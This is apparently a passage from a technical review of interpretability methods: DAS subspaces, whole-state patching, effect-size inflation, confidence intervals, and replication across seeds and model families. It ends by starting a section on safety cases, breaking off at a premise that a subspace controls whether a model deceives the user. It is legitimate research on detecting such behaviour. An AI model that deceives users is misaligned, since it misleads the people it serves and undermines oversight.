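Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry. If the digits are chosen at random, a model that always assumed there was no carry would get only about 55% of the sums right. Removing the learned subspace lowers accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points. That is slightly more than the loss from removing random subspaces, so the learned subspace may contribute a little, but the model doesn't depend on it.

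Ablation can miss a mechanism that the model uses. Sutter and colleagues note that other components may compensate for the ablation. A second copy of the information elsewhere in the model would also hide the mechanism. One way to check for compensation is to hold the outputs of later heads and MLPs at their original values, so that they can't respond to the ablation. This also blocks the subspace's normal effects through those components, so it measures only the direct effect on the output.

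Ablating something known to matter also helps, because if that does no harm either, the test is too weak to support any conclusion. Even a convincing negative result applies only to the subspace tested. The model must handle carries somehow to add correctly, and it may represent them non-linearly.

### When tasks share a steering direction

None of these papers tests parasite features across tasks, so the consequence for transfer is inferred from their results. Two tasks with the same answer words can share a steering direction, such as one that favours "are" over "is". A subspace trained on one task may include that direction and so work on the other task, even if the model processes the two inputs separately until it chooses the word.

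For instance, suppose that in the two-number example, a second task stores its relevant property in a third number, which the model uses to set the second number to −0.2 for "is" or 0.2 for "are". The 45° direction from the gender task ignores the third number but still carries half the difference in the second, moving it from −0.2 to 0, which would count as 50% transfer on a log-odds scale. A rank-two subspace containing both of the first two numbers would transfer completely. In both cases, the tasks share only the last step before the answer.

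This could explain some of the transfer between the five mental-space builders, which Steele and colleagues did not test with mismatched colours. The risk is smaller for grammar across languages, because the answer words differ. But a model could still have one direction that favours plural verbs in every language. That mechanism would be shared, but it would be much narrower than a shared way of tracking the subject.

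The same tests can help to separate these possibilities if the researcher runs them on both tasks:

1. **Remove the subspace from ordinary inputs.** If both tasks depend on it, both should get worse than they do after removing random subspaces of the same rank. An unrelated task with the same answer words should be unaffected if the subspace belongs to a mechanism that only the first two share.
2. **Plot the natural states of both tasks.** Use the map trained on the first task for both. The second task's states should fall in the regions that produce their own correct answers. If they are separated only along the steering direction, the tasks may share only the output step.
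3. **Change the answer words.** Ask for a code instead of a colour, for example, and swap the original subspace without retraining it. A subspace that selects which space's colour to use should still work, while one that pushes towards "blue" should not.

If ablation harms both tasks but not the unrelated one, and transfer persists with the new words, a shared output step becomes a much less likely explanation. If ablation also harms the unrelated task and transfer disappears with the new words, the original test probably detected only the shared output step.

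## Measuring the size of the effect

A learned subspace can have a larger effect than every null and still control very little of the behaviour. Suppose swapping a random low-rank subspace changes the log odds of the answer by about 0.01, and swapping the learned one changes them by 0.2. The learned subspace would have a larger effect than all 999 random draws, for a p-value of 0.001. But if changing the input itself moves the log odds by 7, the subspace accounts for only 3% of that difference. The p-value is small because the random swaps do almost nothing, so even a weak effect stands out.

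A very large effect can be poor evidence too. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that training often finds a small part of a state that, when swapped, moves the output further than swapping the entire state does. Since the entire state includes that part, the information in the part can't explain the extra effect.

### Whole-state patching as the reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz measure effects as multiples of the total effect T, the change in log odds when the whole input changes from base to source. In the key/keys example from Pythia-1b, T is 6.96, and the attention-head direction that Yao and colleagues found has an effect of 0.72 T.

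They compare a learned effect with G, the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Measuring G requires no training, so no training objective can inflate it. G equals T exactly when the patch replaces either all positions of a layer or the readout, which is the last layer's output at the final position. Everything the model computes afterwards depends only on those states, so replacing them reproduces the source run's output.

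At a single word in a middle layer, G has to be measured. For example, suppose the base is the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the source has "vile" and "hated" in place of "sweet" and "cherished". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole state at either changed word in layer 2 moves the verdict about half as far as swapping the whole layer, because the other word still comes from the base. G can also exceed T. In Pythia-410m, swapping the states of both words gave a G of about 1.2 T, so effects at such places should be compared with G.

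### How a part can exceed the whole

To first order, the effects of swapping orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. At the readout in the movie review, swapping one learned direction has an effect of 3.0 T, and swapping the whole state has an effect of 1 T. Swapping the other 895 directions together must therefore have an effect of about −2.0 T, which pushes the verdict away from the source's answer.

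This can happen even if the model doesn't have a strong sentiment mechanism and a separate one working against it. Suppose a state has two numbers and the output is their sum. The source differs from the base by (1, 0), so swapping the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping only the direction (0.92, 0.38), which lies between the first axis and the diagonal, changes the state by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The rest of the difference, (0.15, −0.35), lowers the output by 0.21.

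The second number is the same in both inputs, but the swap still raises it by 0.35. Swapping the rest of the state too would have cancelled that rise, so the gain comes from leaving the rest out. Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway is an extreme case, in which swapping the whole state has no effect but swapping the learned direction does.

The possible excess depends on the angle θ between the average change in the state and the direction the output reads. If all pairs share the same readout direction, the largest effect of any single direction, relative to the whole state, is

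½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is 1 at 0°, so no direction has a larger effect than the whole, and it rises to 1.5 at 60°. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Before training any direction, they used the angle to predict the largest effect, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model.

### Changing only the training objective

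Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer even after the swap's effect exceeds that of the source input itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this causes the excess by training directions from the same starting points with different losses. They used 90 tasks and fourteen models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

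| Training objective at the readout | Resulting effect |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the source's answer | Median of 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model |
| Matching the source run's whole next-token distribution | Median of 0.91 to 1.06 T, depending on the model |
| Squared error, with T as the target | Within 3.0% of T in the median case |

In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some single direction could significantly exceed T, and searching with cross-entropy found one in 1,096 of them. No single direction could do so on some tasks, including naming the recipient of a gift from twenty possible names. On that task, subspaces of rank 16 and above exceeded T, so a low score at rank one doesn't rule out exceeding T at higher ranks.

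The whole state carries everything that differs between the inputs, which could make it an unfair reference. If the source also changed something that favours the base's answer, a subspace that isolated the right variable would beat the whole state for a good reason. The agreement tasks in CausalGym do change the noun along with its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, and cross-entropy still reached a median of 1.20 to 2.14 T, about the same as before. This makes the objection much weaker, though a feature tied to the plural form itself could still play a role.

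DAS and whole-state patching were also compared away from the readout, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of these. At 4,300, DAS moved the output significantly while patching the whole state had no detectable positive effect. Most of the DAS effects at those 4,300 combinations were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but a map of significant results would still mark all of them as relevant.

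Much of this excess comes from attention. A learned swap can make the last word attend to a position that would otherwise receive little of its attention. When the researchers froze attention at its values in the base run, the summed excess fell by 58%, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect.

The target matters more than the type of loss. With squared error and T as the target, the learned effects still overshot G at these inner sites, by almost as much as with cross-entropy. They ended up close to G when the target was each site's own G.

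### DAS in the CausalGym ranking

CausalGym ranks methods by effect size and places DAS first. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided DAS's published scores by those of whole-state patching and found median ratios of 2.1 to 3.1 across the nine model sizes. So although DAS's average effect in Pythia-1.4B is nearly three times that of a linear probe, this is not good evidence that DAS located the grammatical properties better. On CausalGym's arbitrary-label control, DAS was no more selective than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of the nine sizes.

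They also found an error in the released code, which mixes up the base and source token positions on 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected it and reran those tasks on five model sizes. The simple difference of averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-state effect to 96–98%, while DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as whole-state patching. Linear probes, which like the difference of averages ignore the effect on the output, reached 96–100%. Two methods that use the states without their labels, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, stayed at 12–36%.

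### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check that takes at most five forward passes per test pair:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval. Some states matter only in combination, so also measure how much this one adds when swapped together with one other region of the sentence, and use the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence.
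3. If the learned swap has an effect but the whole state has no detectable positive effect, don't conclude that the model uses that place.

They also advise repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. For the movie review, the check gives:

| Place of the swap | Learned effect (T) | Whole-state effect (T) | Ratio | Share of the learned effect lost when attention is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
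| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | Not meaningful | 88% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 has only a tenth of the total effect, so most of the 0.86 measured there is in excess of the whole state's effect. Comparing effect sizes alone would miss this and make "cherished" look like a better site than "sweet" at layer 8.

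The check measures only size, so a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the direction represents the intended variable. It also doesn't show whether an excess is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues might argue, evidence of a structure the model could use. The measurements cover only base models and, inside the network, only single directions.

Whole-state patching is also the wrong reference when the hypothesis predicts something other than the source's answer. In the carry example, the source is 30 + 47 and the predicted answer is 32. Swapping the whole state just before the output would give 77, which counts as a failure even if the model has a carry variable.

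### Consequences for transfer scores

Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't study the transfer index, so its problems described here are an inference from their results.

A flip rate can't show whether an effect exceeds T, because on an average key/keys pair, any swap with an effect above half of T changes the answer. Effects of 0.6 T, 1 T and 3 T therefore all count as one flip. At the readout, DAS and whole-state patching both scored 100% accuracy in 317 of the 1,103 cases where the effect of DAS exceeded T.

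Steele and colleagues trained their subspaces to maximise the probability of the source's colour, which is the kind of objective that produces an excess. Their within-task flip rates are all 1.00, so the ceiling of their index could hide a large excess. The cross-task rates also don't show how far the log odds moved.

Switching to log odds makes the excess visible, but an inflated ceiling then lowers the index. Suppose that a subspace has an effect of 3.0 T on task A, where it was trained, and 0.9 T on task B, and that the random floor is zero:

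| Whole-state effect on task B | Index from flip rates | Index from log odds, with the effect on A as the ceiling | Effect on B relative to its whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 T | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 T | 1.00 | 0.30 | 9 |

In the first row, the subspace reproduces nearly all of the state's effect on task B. In the second row, almost all the apparent transfer is excess. The comparison with task B's own whole-state effect distinguishes the two cases, whereas neither index can.

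The sentiment tasks are a real example of an inflated ceiling. At the readout, cross-entropy directions reached a median of 3.35 T on the kind of sentence they were trained on. A direction trained on movie reviews and tested on another template reached a median of 0.83 T. Transfer is about 25% if the ceiling is the learned effect, but 83% if the ceiling is the effect the new input itself produces. Much of the drop comes from losing the excess above T. The remaining 0.83 T may not all be genuine, since it could include a smaller excess.

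Mueller and colleagues handle a similar problem well with a circuit metric that measures distance from the full model's behaviour in either direction. A circuit that produces 120% of the behaviour scores no better than one that produces 80%. A transfer study could treat effects above the whole-state reference the same way.

### Choosing the best layer

Reporting the best of many layers also inflates a score. If 24 layers have the same true effect and independent random errors, the highest score will on average be about 1.95 standard deviations above the true value. For a true flip rate of 0.33 measured on 160 items, the standard deviation is 0.037, so noise would raise the best layer's score to about 0.40. Neighbouring layers usually have similar errors, which makes the inflation smaller.

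Published gaps between the best layer and the average can be large. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the best layer scores 65% for the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, while the average over layers is 54%. For a method that selects individual neurons, the best layer scores 99% on one multiple-choice variable in Gemma-2 2B, while the average is 82%. These gaps partly reflect real differences between layers, because a variable may be present in some and absent from others. But a best-layer score can be compared only with a null score that was also taken from its best layer. Alternatively, researchers can choose the layer on separate data and report its score on new items.

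In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues reported a single sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b that scored 109.8% at the best of 24 layers. Their code swaps the direction at every position of a layer. Patching the whole state at those positions scores exactly 100%, so the single direction appeared to have a larger effect than the whole layer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4% after accounting for the choice of layer. The apparent excess over 100% could easily be noise, especially with only 22 to 28 test prompts per model. The training objective is also a less direct explanation here, because the code trains the direction only at the adjective.

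The interval included 100% in six of the seven models tested and was entirely below 100% in the seventh. The most doubtful case is Pythia-410m, which scored 198.8%. Its interval runs from 91.9% to 271.0%, but it would start at 104.8% without the correction for the small sample. The researchers chose this type of interval after seeing that model's first result, so it is still unclear whether the model's true value is above 100%.

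### Confidence intervals and the units behind them

With n independent items and a flip rate of r, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 √( r (1 − r) / n )

For a flip rate of 0.83 on 160 items, the margin is plus or minus 0.058. The margin on a transfer index is wider, because the index divides by the distance between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 0.37, also measured on 160 items, and a ceiling of 1.00, the index is 0.73 plus or minus about 0.10. A single cell of the transfer matrix therefore can't show whether the true index is above or below 0.7. Narrowing the margin on the flip rate to 0.03 would take about 600 items.

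The same problem affects the evidence for separate routers. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues tested router transfer on 90 items and found it below their limit of 0.30. If the random floor is near zero and the full effect near one, a score close to 0.30 on 90 items has a margin of error of about 0.09. A score just under the limit would therefore be clearly low, but it wouldn't show with confidence that the true transfer is below 0.30.

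Pooling trials can make results look much more precise than they are. The twenty transfer cells have 160 items each, so pooling them gives 3,200 trials per seed and a margin of error of only 0.013. But Qwen's average flip rate ranged from 0.81 to 0.85 across three seeds, so training a new subspace can change the score by more than that margin.

Items, seeds, tasks and models are different units, and each supports a different generalisation:

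| Unit resampled | Uncertainty it describes |
|---|---|
| Items | How this subspace would do on more sentences of the same kind |
| Training seeds | How another subspace from the same procedure would do |
| Tasks | How the result would carry over to other tasks of this type |
| Models | How the result would carry over to other language models |

An interval based on 3,200 items says nothing about the last two rows, for which the mental-space study has five tasks and three models.

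Items may not be independent either. Tanyel and Ayvaz usually test each pair in both directions, so they resample each pair together with its reverse. As a result, 100 test pairs often amount to 50 independent units. In six of their sentiment templates, all the pairs come from 10 to 21 sentences. The mental-space items also reuse a few colours and sentence frames. A margin of 0.06 is therefore probably too narrow if the claim is about English text in general.

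### Inputs on which the mechanism fails

An average can combine inputs on which a swap always works with inputs on which it never does. At "cherished" in layer 10, DAS had an average effect of 0.86 T. In one of the three training runs, nearly all of the effect came from turning positive reviews negative, and the effect was only 0.03 T on the half of the pairs with a positive source.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on naming the recipient of a gift, one input at a time. The same connection often had very different effects on inputs from the same distribution. They recommend repeating the whole analysis on resampled datasets, as they did 100 times, and reporting how much the result changes.

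Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, identify the inputs on which an explanation fails. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a simple comparison that is true half the time. The model was 99.7% accurate. At one position in layer 7, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78.

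A score of 0.78 might suggest a noisy version of the right variable. To find out, the researchers used four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate subspace.
3. Link two inputs if swapping the subspace gives the predicted answer in both directions, then look for a group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

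The inputs split according to whether "A and B" was true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them, as we would expect if the subspace held only C. The score also fits this explanation quite well. When the source's C is true, the predicted answer is "true" and the swap always produces it. When C is false, the swap succeeds only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 81%. The subspace may hold one part of the calculation almost perfectly, rather than a rough version of the answer.

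A cross-task flip rate of 0.83 has the same ambiguity. Each swap might have a 17% chance of failing, or the swap might always fail on 17% of the items. Testing each item with ten different sources would help distinguish these cases. In the first case, the swap would succeed about eight times out of ten on most items, and in the second, it would succeed either every time or never on each item. If the failures were concentrated in one kind of sentence, the claim of a shared mechanism should exclude that kind.

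### Testing the metrics on systems with known structure

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a trained language model, so it is hard to tell whether a metric measures the right thing. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested over thirty metrics on ten systems whose correct explanations they knew. The systems include a compiled transformer, a simulated gas and a transistor-level model of the 6502 processor. For each system, the researchers also created wrong explanations to see whether the metrics would reject them.

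Metrics based on interventions did best, but IIA detected only two of six deliberately planted errors, partly because it checks only the final output and can miss mistakes about intermediate steps. IIA also doesn't test whether the parts that an explanation leaves out are irrelevant.

Their own metric, causal abstraction error, detected all six errors. It compares intermediate variables as well as outputs and randomises the parts that the explanation ignores. Without this randomisation, it missed two. The researchers designed both the metric and the tests, and supplied the correct match between system and explanation instead of learning it, so the metric might do worse with a subspace found by DAS. IIA's low score is still a good reason not to report IIA alone.

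About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the errors, but finding rare errors takes more. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the number of random tests needed to find a failure grows in proportion to 1/p. Thirty tests have a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the explanation is wrong on about 10% of inputs, but the same chance requires 299 tests if it is wrong on 1%. Even a perfect flip rate on 160 items is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%.

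### The numbers to report

A reader can judge the size of a transfer effect, and recompute any index built on it, from the following numbers for each pair of tasks:

- The number of test items, and how often the model gives the target answer without a swap.
- The raw within-task and cross-task scores, both as flip rates and as average changes in log odds.
- The total effect of changing the input, and the effect of whole-state patching at the same layer and position on the test task.
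- The effect of swapping everything except the subspace. If this is strongly negative, the learned effect probably includes an excess.
- The floor from random subspaces and from a trained null, each with the same choice of layer and rank as the real subspace.
- The training loss, and how many layers, positions and ranks the researchers tried.
- A confidence interval for each score and for the index, with the unit they resampled.
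- The spread of effects across items, and any kind of input on which the swap usually fails.

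## Replicating across seeds, model sizes and model families

Even a precisely measured effect in one model may depend on the search that found the subspace, the training run that produced the model, or the developer's choice of data. Researchers call it replication when they change any of these and repeat the test, but each change rules out a different explanation for the effect.

| What changes | What a repeated result rules out | What it leaves open |
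|---|---|---|
| The seed for fitting the subspace | A lucky starting point in the search | Quirks of this particular model |
| The seed for training the model | An accident of one training run | Dependence on data, design and size |
| The model's size, within a family | Dependence on one width or depth | Dependence on the family's data and training recipe |
| The model family | Dependence on one developer's choices | Artefacts of the method, and anything all the tested families share |

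The three seeds in the mental-space study are for refitting the subspace, which takes little compute. Retraining a language model takes far more, and few developers release several runs of the same model. Pythia is an exception, with nine seeds at each of several sizes up to 410 million parameters. A study of larger models usually has to test another family instead, which changes the seed, data and design at once, so it is hard to tell why a result disappears.

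Random controls need several seeds too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated random attention heads in Pythia 1B as a control. It first used a single draw, which had an effect of 36%, but eight further draws averaged 8%. The paper recommends at least five draws whenever a control's effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

### Retraining the same model

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small GPT-like models from scratch, with 50 runs of most designs and five runs of the largest. They matched each attention head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in layer 5. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. In later layers, the unstable heads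 tended to matter more than their neighbours.

A similarity of 0.70 may indicate less agreement than it appears to. The score takes the best match among eight or sixteen candidates, so it would be well above zero even for unrelated heads.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked a very simple kind of attention head, which attends to the previous token, through the training of 36 Pythia models. These heads appeared after about 1,000 steps in nearly every run. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was less predictable, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the runs might still differ in how they use these heads.

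Retraining can even change the algorithm a model learns. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two models that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The models started from different weights and developed qualitatively different circuits.

### What can match between two models

A replication can succeed at one level and fail at another, so it helps to say which level the claim is about:

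| What matches | Evidence | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both models answer correctly | None is enough, since different mechanisms can give the same answers |
| Transfer pattern | The same pairs of tasks transfer well or badly | The same matrices with the task names shuffled |
| Operation | The same rule predicts the computation in both | Computations known to differ |
| Subspace, after a fitted alignment | A swap from one model controls the other | The same alignment fitted to a network without the mechanism |

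Two models can have the same average transfer but quite different patterns of transfer between tasks. To test whether the pattern replicates, a researcher can correlate the two transfer matrices, then repeatedly shuffle the task names in one and recompute the correlation. Five tasks have 120 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. In the mental-space study, paintings were the weakest training task in all three models. If each model's weakest task were random, all three would agree one time in 25, so the agreement is modest evidence that the weakness is real.

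Models can share an operation without using the same directions for it. The SELECT and LOAD rules, for instance, worked in three model families, with separately learned maps for each model. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* gives a simpler example, in which small transformers learned a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Each network used a three-dimensional subspace. The subspaces of separately trained networks were nearly at right angles, which is unsurprising for such small subspaces, but they reproduced the same eigenvalues, which describe how the chain settles over time.

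### Learned features that transfer after a rotation

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether features learned in one training run work in another. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which encode a model's state as features and then rebuild the state from them. McCann scored the rebuilt states by explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average state. The models were a two-layer transformer trained on brackets and nine runs of Pythia-70m.

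| States given to the autoencoder | Bracket model, internal layers | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| From another run, unchanged | Below 0 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| From another run, after a fitted rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Random noise with matching mean and covariance | 0.94 to 0.98 | — |

The rotation came from orthogonal Procrustes alignment on a single batch of text, without retraining the autoencoder. A direction found in one run therefore can't be reused directly in another. A DAS subspace must be either refitted in each model or mapped from one model to another using an alignment.

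The noise baseline makes the raw failure look worse, since random noise scored far better than real states from a sibling model. But it also makes the recovery less impressive, because the noise scored at least 0.94 while sharing only its mean and covariance with the model. A rotation that only aligned the directions in which the two runs vary most could score nearly as well, whether or not the runs had learned the same features.

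A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After the rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. This is good evidence that the runs share some structure, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest.

McCann's account is also hard to reconcile with how closely the decoders' directions matched before any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. The rotations between runs looked statistically like random ones, and after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 features should have a cosine below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started training from the same random directions and stayed close to them. Training them from different starting points would test this.

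McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another model, but a summary post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, still lists the resulting improvement as a prediction. The reconstruction results don't show that a rotated direction has the right effect on the output, and a transfer claim needs that evidence.

### Swapping information between models

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to swaps between networks. Each network gets its own learned rotation, Q. Leaving out a scaling factor, the swap from a source network s into a target network t is

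h_t′ = Q_tᵀ [ (I − D) Q_t h_t + D Q_s h_s ]

As in DAS, the formula rotates the states, swaps the first k coordinates (which D selects), and rotates the result back. The two networks can have states of different sizes, as long as k is the same.

Training works as follows for two networks:

1. Swap the first k coordinates in all four directions: from each network to the other, and between two inputs within each network.
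2. Adjust both rotations so that every swap gives the predicted output, keeping the networks frozen.
3. Test on new inputs, and report the accuracy of the worst direction.

In Grant's main task, a network receives between 1 and 20 items and must produce the same number of responses. For gated recurrent networks, which carry one state from step to step, four shared dimensions were enough to transfer the behaviour between networks trained from different seeds. Transfer accuracy was similar to that of DAS within one network.

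Swaps between a recurrent network and a transformer worked poorly. Earlier work had found that transformers recount the items at each step instead of keeping a running total, so they have no stored count to swap. Standard similarity scores did not reveal this difference because they only compare how the two networks arrange their states. Swapping can therefore fail, as it should, when two networks solve the same task differently.

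Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to be toxic or nontoxic. Swaps worked better between toxic copies than between toxic and nontoxic ones. But all the copies came from the same original model, so this was a much easier comparison than one between model families.

### The freedom in a fitted map

Fitting a separate map for each network gives the search more freedom. With states of 128 numbers and k = 4, DAS in one network has 4 × 124 = 496 adjustable numbers. Aligning two networks takes twice as many, plus six for how their four coordinates match up, for a total of 998.

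The size of the search matters less than what it can replace. Model stitching, an older method, learns a map from one network's whole state to another's. In Grant's counting task, stitching worked almost perfectly even at rank two. The map only has to produce one adequate state for each answer, and it can use information that the source network ignores.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. If each cluster corresponds to one class, the stitching map can send that cluster to any state that produces the class, even if the noise doesn't resemble the classifier's own representation. Successful stitching is therefore poor evidence that two models share a mechanism.

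Grant's method is stricter because the same coordinates must also work for swaps within each network, and the rest of the target's state stays in place. But Grant acknowledges that the method can't guarantee that it removes irrelevant activity, so dormant pathways remain possible. Fitting the maps between a trained network and one with random weights would be a suitable null baseline.

For a claim about many tasks, researchers should also test the maps on a task they were not trained on. A researcher could fit the maps on paintings, freeze them, and then swap states between models on beliefs, using mismatched colours. If the swap selected the right space, the match between the two models would extend to how the tasks are related, as well as to each task separately. Refitting the maps for beliefs would lose this information.

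### Comparing numbers in different model families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (ICLR 2026) studied how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Within the Qwen family, the circuits were highly consistent across sizes and architecture versions. A small set of attention heads wrote the relevant signal into the model's state.

In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All these models can perform the comparison, but a researcher who studied only Qwen would have described a mechanism that the others don't seem to have.

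The agreement among the five Qwen models is good evidence that the circuit isn't specific to one model size. It is weaker evidence that the task requires such a circuit in language models generally, because models in a family usually share much of their training data and recipe, so the five results aren't independent.

Circuits can look different and still do the same thing, as the study of word frequency in Pythia found. When circuits differ between model families, a map between the models, or a test of whether the same rule predicts both computations, could show whether the families differ in their algorithm or only in where they carry it out.

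### Artefacts replicate too

Parasite features appeared in Pythia, Qwen, GPT-2 and Llama, and cross-entropy training inflated effects across fourteen models. We should expect such results to recur when their cause is part of the experimental setup, such as the loss function or the flexibility of the map, because repeating the experiment in another model keeps that cause in place.

Suppose a method gives a positive result in 95% of models that have the mechanism and 90% of models that don't. Each positive result then multiplies the odds in favour of the mechanism by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Ten positive results together multiply the odds by only about 1.7, even if the errors are independent. If better controls reduced the false positive rate to 5% and the true positive rate to 80%, a single positive result would multiply the odds by 16.

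A replication should repeat the controls as well as the effect, so each new model needs its own random floor, trained null, whole-state reference and ablation test. A floor measured in one model may be wrong for another, because the two can differ in state width, accuracy without a swap and output sensitivity.

### Counting partial replications

Counting how many models pass a threshold discards most of the information. All three averages in the mental-space study pass at 0.7, but only Pythia's would pass at 0.75. Three models are also too few to say much about the typical model. Treating them as a random sample gives a mean of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.01. The 95% prediction interval for a fourth model would start at about 0.30.

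Even a perfect record leaves considerable doubt. If a result holds in all of n randomly chosen models, the 95% lower bound on the share of models in which it holds is 0.05^(1/n):

| Successes | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 6 of 6 | 61% |
| 14 of 14 | 81% |

If fourteen models come from six families, and models within a family nearly always agree, 61% is the more realistic bound.

When a finding only partly replicates, a paper should report each result separately, because an overall verdict of success or failure would hide some of them. In Falcon3-3B, for example, transfer between mental spaces was about as high as in Qwen, but the separation between reporting a colour and reasoning from it was much less clear.

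Models that can't do the task should be counted separately from failed replications, because they have no mechanism for the test to find. Researchers should set the required accuracy before running the transfer test and report how many models they excluded. The conclusion then applies only to models that can do the task.

The swap is still worth running on the excluded models as a null baseline. If transfer is as high in models that can't do the task as in those that can, the test is probably detecting something else. Pythia is one reason for concern, because its transfer between mental spaces was high even though its answers were at chance.

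### Which models the sample represents

These calculations assume random sampling, which doesn't happen in practice. Trott points out that developers release models for research or commercial reasons, not to cover the range of possible designs. Interpretability researchers then choose among those that are open and small enough to run. It is hard to say what population Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B represent, beyond open models of about that size.

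A narrower claim is often easier to defend. Nine training runs of one Pythia model can support a conclusion about what that design and dataset tend to produce, and adding other sizes can show a trend with model size. A claim about language models in general needs variation in data, design and training methods, preferably with only one of these changing at a time.

Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, differ greatly from the models in most of these samples. They are usually much larger, and their developers train them extensively after the initial training on text prediction, often to reason at length before answering. Most of the transfer tests measure a single next-word prediction in a small model. A larger model might have separate mechanisms for tasks where a small model has to reuse the same mechanism, or it might have learned a more general mechanism that the small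 model lacks. Results from small models don't show which is more likely.

One argument for extrapolating is that models seem to become more alike as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of this apparent trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. Wider states raise some scores even for unrelated models, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score.

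They corrected for both by shuffling which inputs correspond between the models and repeating the entire calculation, including the search for the best layers. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of states then disappeared, but the models still matched on which inputs are close neighbours. This is evidence of some common structure, though two models could match in this way and still use the information differently.

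### Extrapolating to frontier models

Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, reviews a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel in which the difficulty takes the form of a circle.

Researchers study a substitute because they can't study the target directly, but they seem to need the facts they lack about the target to know that the substitute is suitable.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages at which the two are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically run the experiment on people, so they compared how each species processes the toxin. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified it very effectively but rats and humans did not, so rats were the better guide to humans.

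For mental spaces, the stage to compare across models is when a model selects a space as it answers. The colour-word subspaces transferred in every comparison, so they would reveal little about where models differ. A researcher could run the mismatched-colour test at this stage in several sizes of one family, then in the largest open models available. If the result stayed the same as size and training changed, it would be more reasonable to extrapolate a little further.

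Developers of closed models can run the swaps on their own models, so the circularity mainly constrains outside researchers, who see only the outputs. Outputs alone can't confirm a shared mechanism, though they can rule out some hypotheses, for instance if a model handles beliefs well but fails on paintings.

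## Relying on a shared mechanism in a safety argument

A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. A shared mechanism could support one like this:

1. On the test tasks, a certain subspace controls whether the model deceives the user.
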